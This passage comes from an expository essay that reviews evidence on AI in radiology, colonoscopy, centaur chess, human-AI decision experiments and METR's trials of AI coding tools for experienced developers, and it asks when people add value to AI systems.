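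Hinton has since conceded most of this. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). A year later, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he explained that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked people and took a job interpreting scans all day. He had also not expected that cheaper reading would lead to more scans. He still thinks AI will eventually read nearly all of them, with doctors consulted on a few tricky ones, but he no longer gives a date, which makes his revised forecast as hard to refute as Mindell's.

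### Computer-aided detection

Radiologists had nearly two decades of experience with automated reading when Hinton spoke. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. The radiologist reviews the marks and decides whether the woman needs further tests. In tests on selected mammograms, this *computer-aided detection* software had marked most of the cancers. In 2001 American radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

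Researchers judge a reader of mammograms by two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whose mammograms the reader flags, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom the reader clears. A reader can raise sensitivity by flagging more women, but this lowers specificity, and flagging fewer women has the opposite effect.

In 2007 Joshua Fenton, of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published a study of the software in ordinary practice, linking 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities to cancer registries. At the seven facilities that introduced the software between 1998 and 2002, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could easily have been chance, because only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms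 rose only from 4.15 to 4.20. Radiologists had to dismiss nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer.

The radiologist Constance Lehman and her colleagues repeated the comparison in 2015 with digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when radiologists were used to the software. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. At the time, American patients and insurers were paying over $400 million a year for the use of the software.

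Some of Lehman's results were worse. Among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Perhaps they looked less carefully at areas the software hadn't marked, as Bainbridge's account of monitoring would suggest. But neither study assigned mammograms at random, so radiologists may have used the software on harder cases. Lehman's team advised caution about this comparison.

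The evidence was more mixed than these two studies suggest. A 2008 trial, reported by AuntMinnie, found that one radiologist with the software did about as well as two without it. European screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram, so the software might have replaced one of them even though it did little to help a radiologist working alone. Someone who relied on this history in 2016 would have expected new detection software to spread quickly, produce many false alarms and leave radiologists in their jobs. That person would have been right about the jobs but too pessimistic about what the software could do.

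### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on modern AI comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a trial in Sweden's public screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists or with the help of AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

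Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) gives the earlier results on cancers found and on workload.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
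| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

*Interval cancers*, which appear between screenings, matter because finding more cancers is not always good. Some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher, and they only just succeeded.

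With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced within two years. The expert panel considers finding them a benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but later screening rounds will be needed to show how many of these women benefited from an early diagnosis.

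AI clearly did more in the Swedish trial than the old software did in American clinics. This may be partly because modern systems learn from very large collections of past scans, which would support one of the main arguments for the break view. But the Swedish researchers also used their system differently, to decide which mammograms needed a second reader, and the trial's results cannot show how much each difference contributed.

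Results from ordinary practice support this. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports that radiologists in Germany's national programme found about 18% more cancers when they used AI. The radiologists chose when to use it, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial, but it comes from many more women.

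The 44% cut in the Swedish workload reduced the average from two readings per mammogram to about 1.12, so roughly 12% of mammograms still had a second reader. If every mammogram had only one reader, the saving would be 50%. To save more, a programme would have to let AI clear some mammograms without any human reader.

### AI alone, doctors alone and both together

Karin Dembrower and colleagues tested that possibility in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and the radiologists did not see the AI's results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out how many cancers each combination would have found:

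- AI alone: 246
- Two radiologists: 250
- One radiologist and AI: 261
- Two radiologists and AI: 269

AI alone was about as good as two radiologists, though radiologists still made the final decision about every woman it flagged. Adding AI to either one or two radiologists helped because people and software missed different cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), a later German study that tried adding AI to the usual two readers, describes the Stockholm result as showing that three readers were better than two.

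A Norwegian study from January 2026 gives a reason to doubt that better software will soon far outperform radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of one system on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1% for the older version. Among the cancers that appeared between screenings, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The upgrade made the software agree with radiologists more often but did not help it catch more of the cancers they had missed.

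The researchers suggest that accuracy may be near its limit, since several other systems have reached almost the same overall score. A single upgrade is weak evidence of this. But some interval cancers were probably too small to see or had not yet formed at the time of the mammogram, so no reader, however intelligent, could have found them in the image.

Outside mammography the evidence is more mixed. Smithsonian Magazine describes AI as a colleague that now matches or exceeds doctors' performance, and about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices cleared by early 2026 were for radiology. But Knowable Magazine explains that doctors who work with such tools can trust them too much or dismiss them when they are right, a problem that also appears outside medicine when people and machines make decisions together. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz, quoted in Imaging Technology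 News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), says that detection tools can also slow radiologists down because they have to check which findings are false. Fenton's team had described the same burden nearly 20 years earlier.

Regulators already allow software to read some medical images without a doctor. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting them. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European approval for software that reports on chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal and passes all others to a radiologist. Both permissions are narrow, but clearing normal scans automatically could save a lot of work, because most screening scans are normal. If a programme like the Swedish one let AI clear half of its mammograms, all with low scores, the reduction in readings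 would rise from 44% to about 69%. The programme would then miss any cancers in those scans that the one remaining radiologist would have caught.

### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

The most direct test of Bainbridge's warning about fading skill has come from AI in colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths. AI systems analyze the video and draw a box around anything suspicious. Doctors track the quality of their own work by the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

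In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas less often in unaided colonoscopies after the centres introduced AI assistance in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the AI was available, they used it on some days and not on others. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations in the three months after. The researchers suspected that the doctors had grown used to the AI's help and become less attentive without it.

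A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The study had no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, and it had different patients in each period. The centres also did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. Even with AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. Either they had lost so much skill in three months that AI could not make up for it, or something else had changed.

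Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, and measured the share of examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers allowed for differences between patients, only the improvement during AI use was statistically significant. The six experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

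These experienced doctors are the ones to compare with the Polish group. Given the statistical uncertainty, their true rate after AI could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%. A fall of six percentage points, as in Poland, is unlikely, but a fall of three or four is quite possible and would matter to patients. The Norwegian study also has no control group, and most of its doctors used AI for only about 100 examinations. They then stopped using it completely, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without it, which may encourage doctors to rely on AI even on days when they don't have it.

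Together, the two studies don't prove that experienced doctors lose skill. Beginners are a separate problem, because they may never acquire the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but the study included only six people. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) argues that no one can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice the machine's errors. The airline pilots who kept their hand-flying skills in Casner's simulator study had all learned to fly by hand first, but a radiologist who starts training today may read very few scans without AI.

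### Jobs, pay and vacancies

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiologist jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Gans notes that radiology residency programmes, which train doctors in the specialty, offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. The Mayo Clinic, a hospital group that makes heavy use of AI, has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400 (Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*).

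Residency in radiology takes five or six years, so the doctors who began in 2016 finished in 2021 or 2022. If programmes had followed Hinton's advice and stopped admitting people in 2016, the country would by now be missing about five graduating classes, or more than 5,000 radiologists if each class had about 1,100, in addition to the vacancies it already has.

Some of the evidence people cite about radiologists is about other jobs. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, points out that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than one would expect for its size. Technologists operate the scanners and don't interpret the images, so Hinton's forecast did not cover them. Their shortage suggests that demand for imaging is strong, but it isn't evidence of whether AI can interpret the images.

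These figures refute the forecast of a collapse within ten years. They don't show that AI has had no effect on employment, because the shortage might be even worse without it. They also cannot show which of the usual explanations for the shortage is right. That matters because better AI would remove only some of the proposed causes.

### Why radiologists kept their jobs

**The models were too narrow.** Gans summarises an analysis by the writer Deena Mousa, who found that most radiology models look for one condition in one kind of image. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Better AI would remove this obstacle entirely. No one would have to choose the right tool if a general model could describe everything visible in any scan, and developers have already moved from narrow to general systems for text and computer code.

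**Radiologists do more than read images.** Mousa estimates that they spend only about a third of their time interpreting images. They also supervise examinations, discuss results with other doctors, teach, and check whether patients need the scans ordered for them. By Amdahl's law, if AI did all the reading instantly and the other work per scan stayed the same, each radiologist could handle 1.5 times as many scans. A hospital with constant demand would then need a third fewer radiologists, which would be a severe loss of jobs but far from the end of the profession.

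The protection is also uneven. Some radiologists perform procedures that software cannot, such as guiding a catheter through a blood vessel. But half of American radiologists did no such work in 2023, up from a third in 2008, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). As radiologists have specialised, more of them have taken jobs closer to that of Hinton's former student. Better AI could also do some of their other office work, such as drafting reports and checking orders. The start-up Rad AI sells software that writes the conclusions of reports, which the company says saves a radiologist nearly an hour per shift.

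**Demand for scans has risen.** Radiologists' case loads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. An ageing population and wider health insurance coverage in America contributed to this growth, independently of AI. Hinton adds that AI makes each scan cheaper, so doctors order more of them. The demand created by cheaper scans protects radiologists only while each scan still takes some of their time. If AI halves the time they spend on a scan, the number of scans has to double to keep them equally busy, and if AI needs no help, extra scans create no work for them. In breast screening, lower prices cannot raise demand much, because demand depends mainly on how many women are of screening age and how often programmes invite them.

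**The law and insurers require a doctor.** The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Developers who retrain a model must get it approved again. It is also unclear who would be liable if a machine missed a diagnosis, and malpractice insurers are wary because one faulty model could harm patients in many hospitals at once. Better AI would make these rules harder to defend, but legislators and insurers would still have to change them, and radiologists have an obvious interest in persuading them not to.

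Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine and argues that, because they still have jobs, we should be more confident that AI will not displace people in other jobs. The comparison is less useful for other occupations because few are protected, as radiology is, by a public insurer that refuses to pay unless a member of the profession signs off on the work. Hinton expects call-centre workers to fare much worse than radiologists because cheaper service will not make customers call more often.

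Payment rules helped spread computer-aided detection through American clinics before anyone had shown that it found more cancers. They now keep a physician reading every Medicare scan, however capable the software is. If Medicare paid for scans that AI had cleared on its own, radiologists' employment would be a much better measure of how well the software reads scans.

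## Chess and decision tasks: when a human adds to a machine

In the Stockholm screening study, one radiologist and an AI system together found more cancers than either two radiologists or the AI alone. Medical studies cannot yet show how long such a gain lasts, because the software is recent and keeps changing. Chess has a longer record. Players have worked with computers in competition since 1998, and every game has an undisputed result. For some years people with computers beat computers alone, which fitted the continuity view well. The advantage then faded and was hard to find by the early 2020s.

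### Two amateurs with three computers

In May 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that computers seemed to be good at what people did badly, and vice versa, so he wondered what would happen if they played as partners. In June 1998 he tried this format, which he called *advanced chess*, against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had a PC with a chess program and a database of past games. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier.

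Kasparov concluded that the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. That is plausible, though ten games is a small sample. The match suggests that computers narrow the gap between unequal players. It could not show whether the players added anything to the programs, because no program played alone.

In 2005 the website Playchess held a *freestyle* tournament, which people could enter with any mix of teammates and computers. Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, had two entries, and both went out before the quarter-finals. With four players left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet. Four days later two amateurs from New Hampshire, school sports coach Steven Cramton and database administrator Zackary Stephen, won the event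 using three ordinary computers.

Their American ratings were 1685 and just under 1400. Chess ratings follow the *Elo system*, in which a player rated *d* points above an opponent expects to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Without a computer, Cramton could have expected about one point in 110 games against a grandmaster rated 2500.

The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked candidate moves, usually three at most, from their own experience or from what the programs agreed on. Each analysed some of the moves, and they compared evaluations from Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had studied how each program evaluated particular kinds of position and where it failed to look far enough ahead. In the game that decided the final, they used an opening that Stephen had tested in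 hundreds of games between programs. At move 23 they rejected the move that nearly every program ranked first, and they won the game.

Kasparov summed up the result by saying that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer, and had also beaten a strong human with a machine and a worse process. Business writers took up this formula. Silberzahn (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told companies that their next competitor would be "a human who works better with a machine than you do". *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer*, in strategy+business, recommended working alongside machines to improve many results.

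The tournament supports a narrower lesson, that skill at working with chess engines is different from skill at chess. Cramton and Stephen were amateurs at chess but specialists in running engines. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (2023), Krakowski, Luger and Raisch compared the same players in ordinary, computer-assisted and engine tournaments. Skill at ordinary chess did not predict skill at working with engines, and the two were sometimes negatively related.

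The lesson also depended on how good engines were in 2005, and later accounts tended to get the date wrong. The strategy+business article puts the amateurs' victory in the 1990s, and Collins, in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, puts it in 1995, before Deep Blue first beat Kasparov. By the time Silberzahn gave his advice in January 2018, an engine had finished ahead of every human-led team in a 2017 freestyle tournament.

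### When the human stopped adding strength

The freestyle results after 2005 are mixed. ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006) describes a team that won in 2006 as "driven by the program Hydra", so it is unclear how much its human members contributed. In June 2007 a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing alone, came first among 112 entrants in the main event (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It came sixth in the final about a week later, which a team led by Vasik Rajlich, a chess master and programmer, won (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). In a 2017 tournament an engine won and the best human-led entry came third.

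A handful of tournaments is weak evidence for the steady decline in the human's value that these results seem to show. Mission Control's fall from first to sixth within days shows how much chance and the choice of opponents could matter. Entrants also used different hardware and opening preparation. Nobody isolated the human's contribution by entering the same engine on the same computer twice, once with a person and once without.

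Engine ratings show how fast the machine half of these teams improved. In September 2020, the twelfth version of Stockfish, a free engine that runs on a laptop, started using a small neural network to evaluate positions. It was rated about 130 Elo points higher than the previous version, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026). By the Elo formula, its expected score against that version was 68%. A human partner who added 50 points to a team could not have made up for using the previous version.

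People have the best chance of adding to an engine's play in correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation generally allows engines. Jon Edwards won the federation's 32nd world championship and wrote about it with some alarm in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). The winner of the 5th championship had finished with twelve more wins than losses (+12). Edwards won with only +2, and one of his wins came from a clerical error.

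In 2017, Edwards could still beat strong opponents by out-researching their engines. Against the Russian champion he played a new twelfth move that seemed, on a quick search, to lose a piece. The engines rated it as strong only after he had led them several moves down the line. Once engines used neural networks, he thought people's main remaining hope was slow manoeuvring in blocked positions, where a plan may take dozens of moves. He tried this in the world final. He needed 37 moves to get his opponent to advance one pawn a single square, and the next step would have reached the limit of 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, when the rules allow a draw. The game was drawn.

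Most correspondence chess games now end in draws. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, puts the share of draws at about 95% between top correspondence players and much lower among weaker ones. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share at around 98% in many tournaments. Nickel was organising a trial of a new scoring system that gives extra credit for a draw with more material left on the board.

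A high draw rate limits how much the human's contribution could be worth. If 98% of games are drawn and one side wins all the others, that side scores 51%, an advantage of about seven Elo points. The change from one version of Stockfish to the next was worth almost 20 times as much. A high draw rate does not prove that the human adds nothing, however. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, so two excellent teams would draw nearly every game even if their human members were still finding good moves.

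The human advantage therefore ended at different times in different kinds of chess, probably by 2017 in games lasting an hour or two and a few years later in correspondence play. Researchers are unlikely to date it more exactly. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) reviewed 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 onwards. Only seven examined whether people and machines do better together than apart, and none of those tested a language model on its own as the human's partner.

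### When an override helps

Suppose that a machine recommends an answer and a person can override it. The result improves only if the person fixes more of the machine's mistakes than they spoil of its right answers. If the machine is right in a share *a* of cases, and the person fixes a share *t* of its mistakes and spoils a share *f* of its right answers, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*) × *t* − *a* × *f*.

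Take a person who fixes half of the machine's mistakes and spoils only 3% of its right answers, which is impressive judgement. This is what happens over 1,000 decisions as the machine improves and the person stays the same:

| Machine alone is right | Mistakes fixed | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 135 | 22 | +113 |
| 90% | 50 | 27 | +23 |
| 99% | 5 | 30 | −25 |

As machines improve, a person has fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to spoil. Once the machine is right more than about 94% of the time, the person introduces more errors than they fix. To improve on the best machine in the table, a person who caught half its mistakes could spoil no more than about one in 200 of its right answers.

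The formula does not include the person's average skill, so someone who is right only 60% of the time can improve a machine that is right 90% of the time, provided they step in only where it is wrong. Someone exactly as accurate as the machine adds nothing by overriding it every time they disagree. The example treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they often aren't. A doctor who catches one missed cancer may do more good than several unnecessary follow-up scans do harm.

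In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) tested the same idea with simulated chess teams. Each team paired Maia, a program that imitates fairly strong human players, with a version of Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. Against a fixed opponent, Maia alone scored 40% and Leela alone 35%.

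With a strong version of Stockfish as manager, the team scored at most 50%, although Stockfish would have scored 94% by playing its own moves. A manager that had learned only from the results of the team's games, without being taught the rules of chess, scored 54%. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that Stockfish chose moves it could have followed up well itself, but its weaker teammates then had to play the rest of the game. Learning the partners' strengths mattered more than expertise in chess, which is close to what Cramton and Stephen said about their engines.

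The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions while Maia stayed the same. The gain shrank, and in the most unequal teams neither manager improved on Leela alone. An "oracle" manager, which could simulate how the game would continue against that particular opponent, still found large gains. So Maia sometimes had the better move even when it was much weaker, but the realistic managers could not tell when. The simulation involved no people, and a human would differ from Maia in some ways, but the results match the history of freestyle chess surprisingly well.

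### The 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the most thorough comparison outside chess. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people, an AI system and the two together performed the same task, yielding 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

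They called it *augmentation* when the combination did better than the person alone, and *synergy* when it did better than both the person and the machine alone. The figures below are Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against human alone | +0.64 |
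| Combination against the better of the two, all tasks | −0.23 |
| – where the human alone was better | +0.46 |
| – where the AI alone was better | −0.54 |
| – in tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| – in tasks of creating something | +0.19 |

People with AI usually did better than people without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI helped when the person was the stronger of the two, but adding the person made the result worse when the AI was stronger. Combinations also did better on creative tasks than on decision tasks, and that difference was statistically significant. The gain on creative tasks could itself be chance, since it rests on only 34 comparisons.

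One set of experiments in the collection used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so in every hundred reviews they spoiled four more of the AI's answers than they fixed. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 birds in every hundred that the AI got wrong. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who know a subject better than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it.

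Average skill therefore matters in practice, although the formula leaves it out, because skilled people can usually tell good advice from bad. The freestyle winners could do this without being strong chess players, but they had practised with the same engines for years. Most participants in these experiments first used the AI in a laboratory and had little chance to learn its weaknesses.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combinations. In a small experiment, whichever of the person or the AI scores higher alone has probably had some luck, so the combination is being compared with an inflated score. This could explain part of a small average loss, but hardly the large difference between the cases where the person was better and those where the AI was. The experiments also varied enormously, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Showing people the AI's confidence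 or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference to synergy, though many designers had hoped that both would help.

### Experiments with language models

Nearly all those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images, with data up to 26 October 2026. AI agents did almost all the searching, reading and calculating, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. They obtained 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier collection.

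Combinations again beat people alone (*g* = +0.53) and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 54 of the 451 experiments had tested the AI alone. Without the eight most unusual experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20 but remains significant. Peer review takes time, so few of these studies can have used the models now on sale. If those models are stronger on their own, the 2024 results suggest that the loss from adding a person has grown since, at least in tasks where the person can only accept or change the answer.

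Combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. The earlier review had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show much. The new result comes from one of many tests that the researchers ran without correcting for the number of tests, and teams that divide their work may differ from others in other ways. The result does fit the override formula, since a person with their own part to do has fewer chances to make the machine's part worse.

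In a similar trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh of Stanford University and his colleagues asked 50 physicians to diagnose patients from written descriptions. Doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual references scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers carefully wrote the instructions for GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own questions, so inexperience with the tool may partly explain why doctors using GPT-4 scored lower than the model did by itself.

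A second, more encouraging Stanford trial, published in 2025, assessed 92 physicians' decisions about treatment and further tests. Those who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who didn't, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. This suggests that the doctors mostly accepted good advice.

Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and his colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Language models given the full descriptions identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in less than 35%, no better than a control group without them. Many left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from several.

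All three studies used models that are now several generations old, and all began with a written case. On a ward, someone first has to examine the patient and find out which symptoms matter. An AI that outperforms doctors on written cases depends on whoever wrote them, and the studies did not measure that person's contribution.

### Does a closed game say anything about open-ended work?

Chess has fixed rules and an agreed goal, and both players can see the whole board. Kasparov called it a "100 percent information game" and contrasted it with poker, where players hide their cards. An engine can also play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Running a company or advising a patient has none of these features, so a defender of the continuity view can reasonably object that people may remain useful in such work long after they have stopped being useful in chess.

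The 2024 review gives the objection some support, since combinations of people and AI did better at creative tasks than at choosing between options. But the 2026 update suggests another explanation. AI alone was well ahead of people in the decision tasks and about equal to them in the creative ones. If people added more to creative work only because the AI was weaker at it, their contribution will shrink as the AI improves, even in open-ended work. AI's recent results in mathematics make it harder to argue that this happens only in closed games.

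People also made a stronger AI less accurate at spotting fake reviews, a task that, unlike chess, has no fixed rules or complete information. Feedback is a better reason for caution about the comparison with chess. Chess players can find out when they have stopped helping because they lose games or points, but a manager who edits an AI's business plan may never learn whether the edits improved it, and could keep editing for years after it stopped being useful. Where a bad answer would do little harm, companies could reduce this risk by leaving a random sample of the AI's answers unedited and comparing the results.

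Ciancarini and Pareschi expect humans to keep contributing, but by selecting tools, setting goals and handling exceptions instead of choosing individual moves. The freestyle winners had already shifted towards selecting tools, and much of their strength came from how they used their engines. Correspondence players have been free to do the same, with weeks to think and any software they like, and they now draw almost every game. In chess, this shift delayed the end of the human advantage by some years but did not prevent it.

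Chess cannot test the goal-setting part of this proposal, because its rules already define winning. In open-ended work, the person who wants something done knows things about it that the machine doesn't. Experiments usually hide this contribution by giving the person and the AI the same instructions. A fairer test would let clients bring their own problems and compare an AI that receives only the initial request, one that can ask the client questions, and one whose work the client also edits. If the second did as well as the third, people would still need to explain what they want, but there would be much less need for them to correct the result.

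## Software development: field results overtaken by newer models

A field study of AI covers the tools people had when the researchers collected their data. The models in the Stanford and Oxford medical studies are already several generations old. In software development, METR's finding that AI slowed experienced programmers down was in doubt within a year. AI agents were thriving in that field while they barely existed in other work, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

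### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe how METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. One of them, who wrote about the trial on domenic.me, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial had four steps:

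1. Each programmer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it.
2. The researchers simulated a coin toss for each task to decide whether to allow AI.
3. The programmer did the task, usually while recording the screen. When the coin toss allowed AI, they could use any tool they liked, or none.
4. They submitted the code to the project's usual review, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and reported how long they had spent.

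When they used AI, it was mostly through Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Tasks took 34% longer on average when AI was allowed, but chance had put slightly harder tasks in that group, judging by forecasts made before the tasks were randomly assigned. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, though the data are compatible with anything from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

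Earlier studies had found large gains, but often under conditions that favoured AI. In one that found a 56% speed-up, programmers built a very basic web server, which probably resembles a lot of the code that models learn from. Others counted lines of code or changes submitted, and AI can raise both without getting more done. In METR's study, programmers who were allowed to use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take. After allowing for the extra time they took, that is still roughly 24% more lines per hour, so counting lines would have suggested a productivity gain even though the tools slowed the programmers down.

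METR avoided this problem by having programmers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. Each programmer did some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill between programmers could not explain the result. The tasks were real work that had to satisfy a project's reviewers, which makes this some of the best field evidence on any AI tool.

The screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept. They lost more time on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help. Woods would have predicted something like this, since the tool replaced some of the typing but created new work for its users.

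The trial could not show that AI slowed down programmers in general. Its 16 participants were experts in mature projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the researchers said that AI might help people much more when they start a new project or work in unfamiliar code. Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before. The researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, but longer practice might still have helped. They also said that better models could reverse the result in the same setting. In preliminary tests, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution by itself, but it left out documentation and tests that the projects required.

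### When programmers refuse to do without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (plausible range 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result is clearly different from zero.

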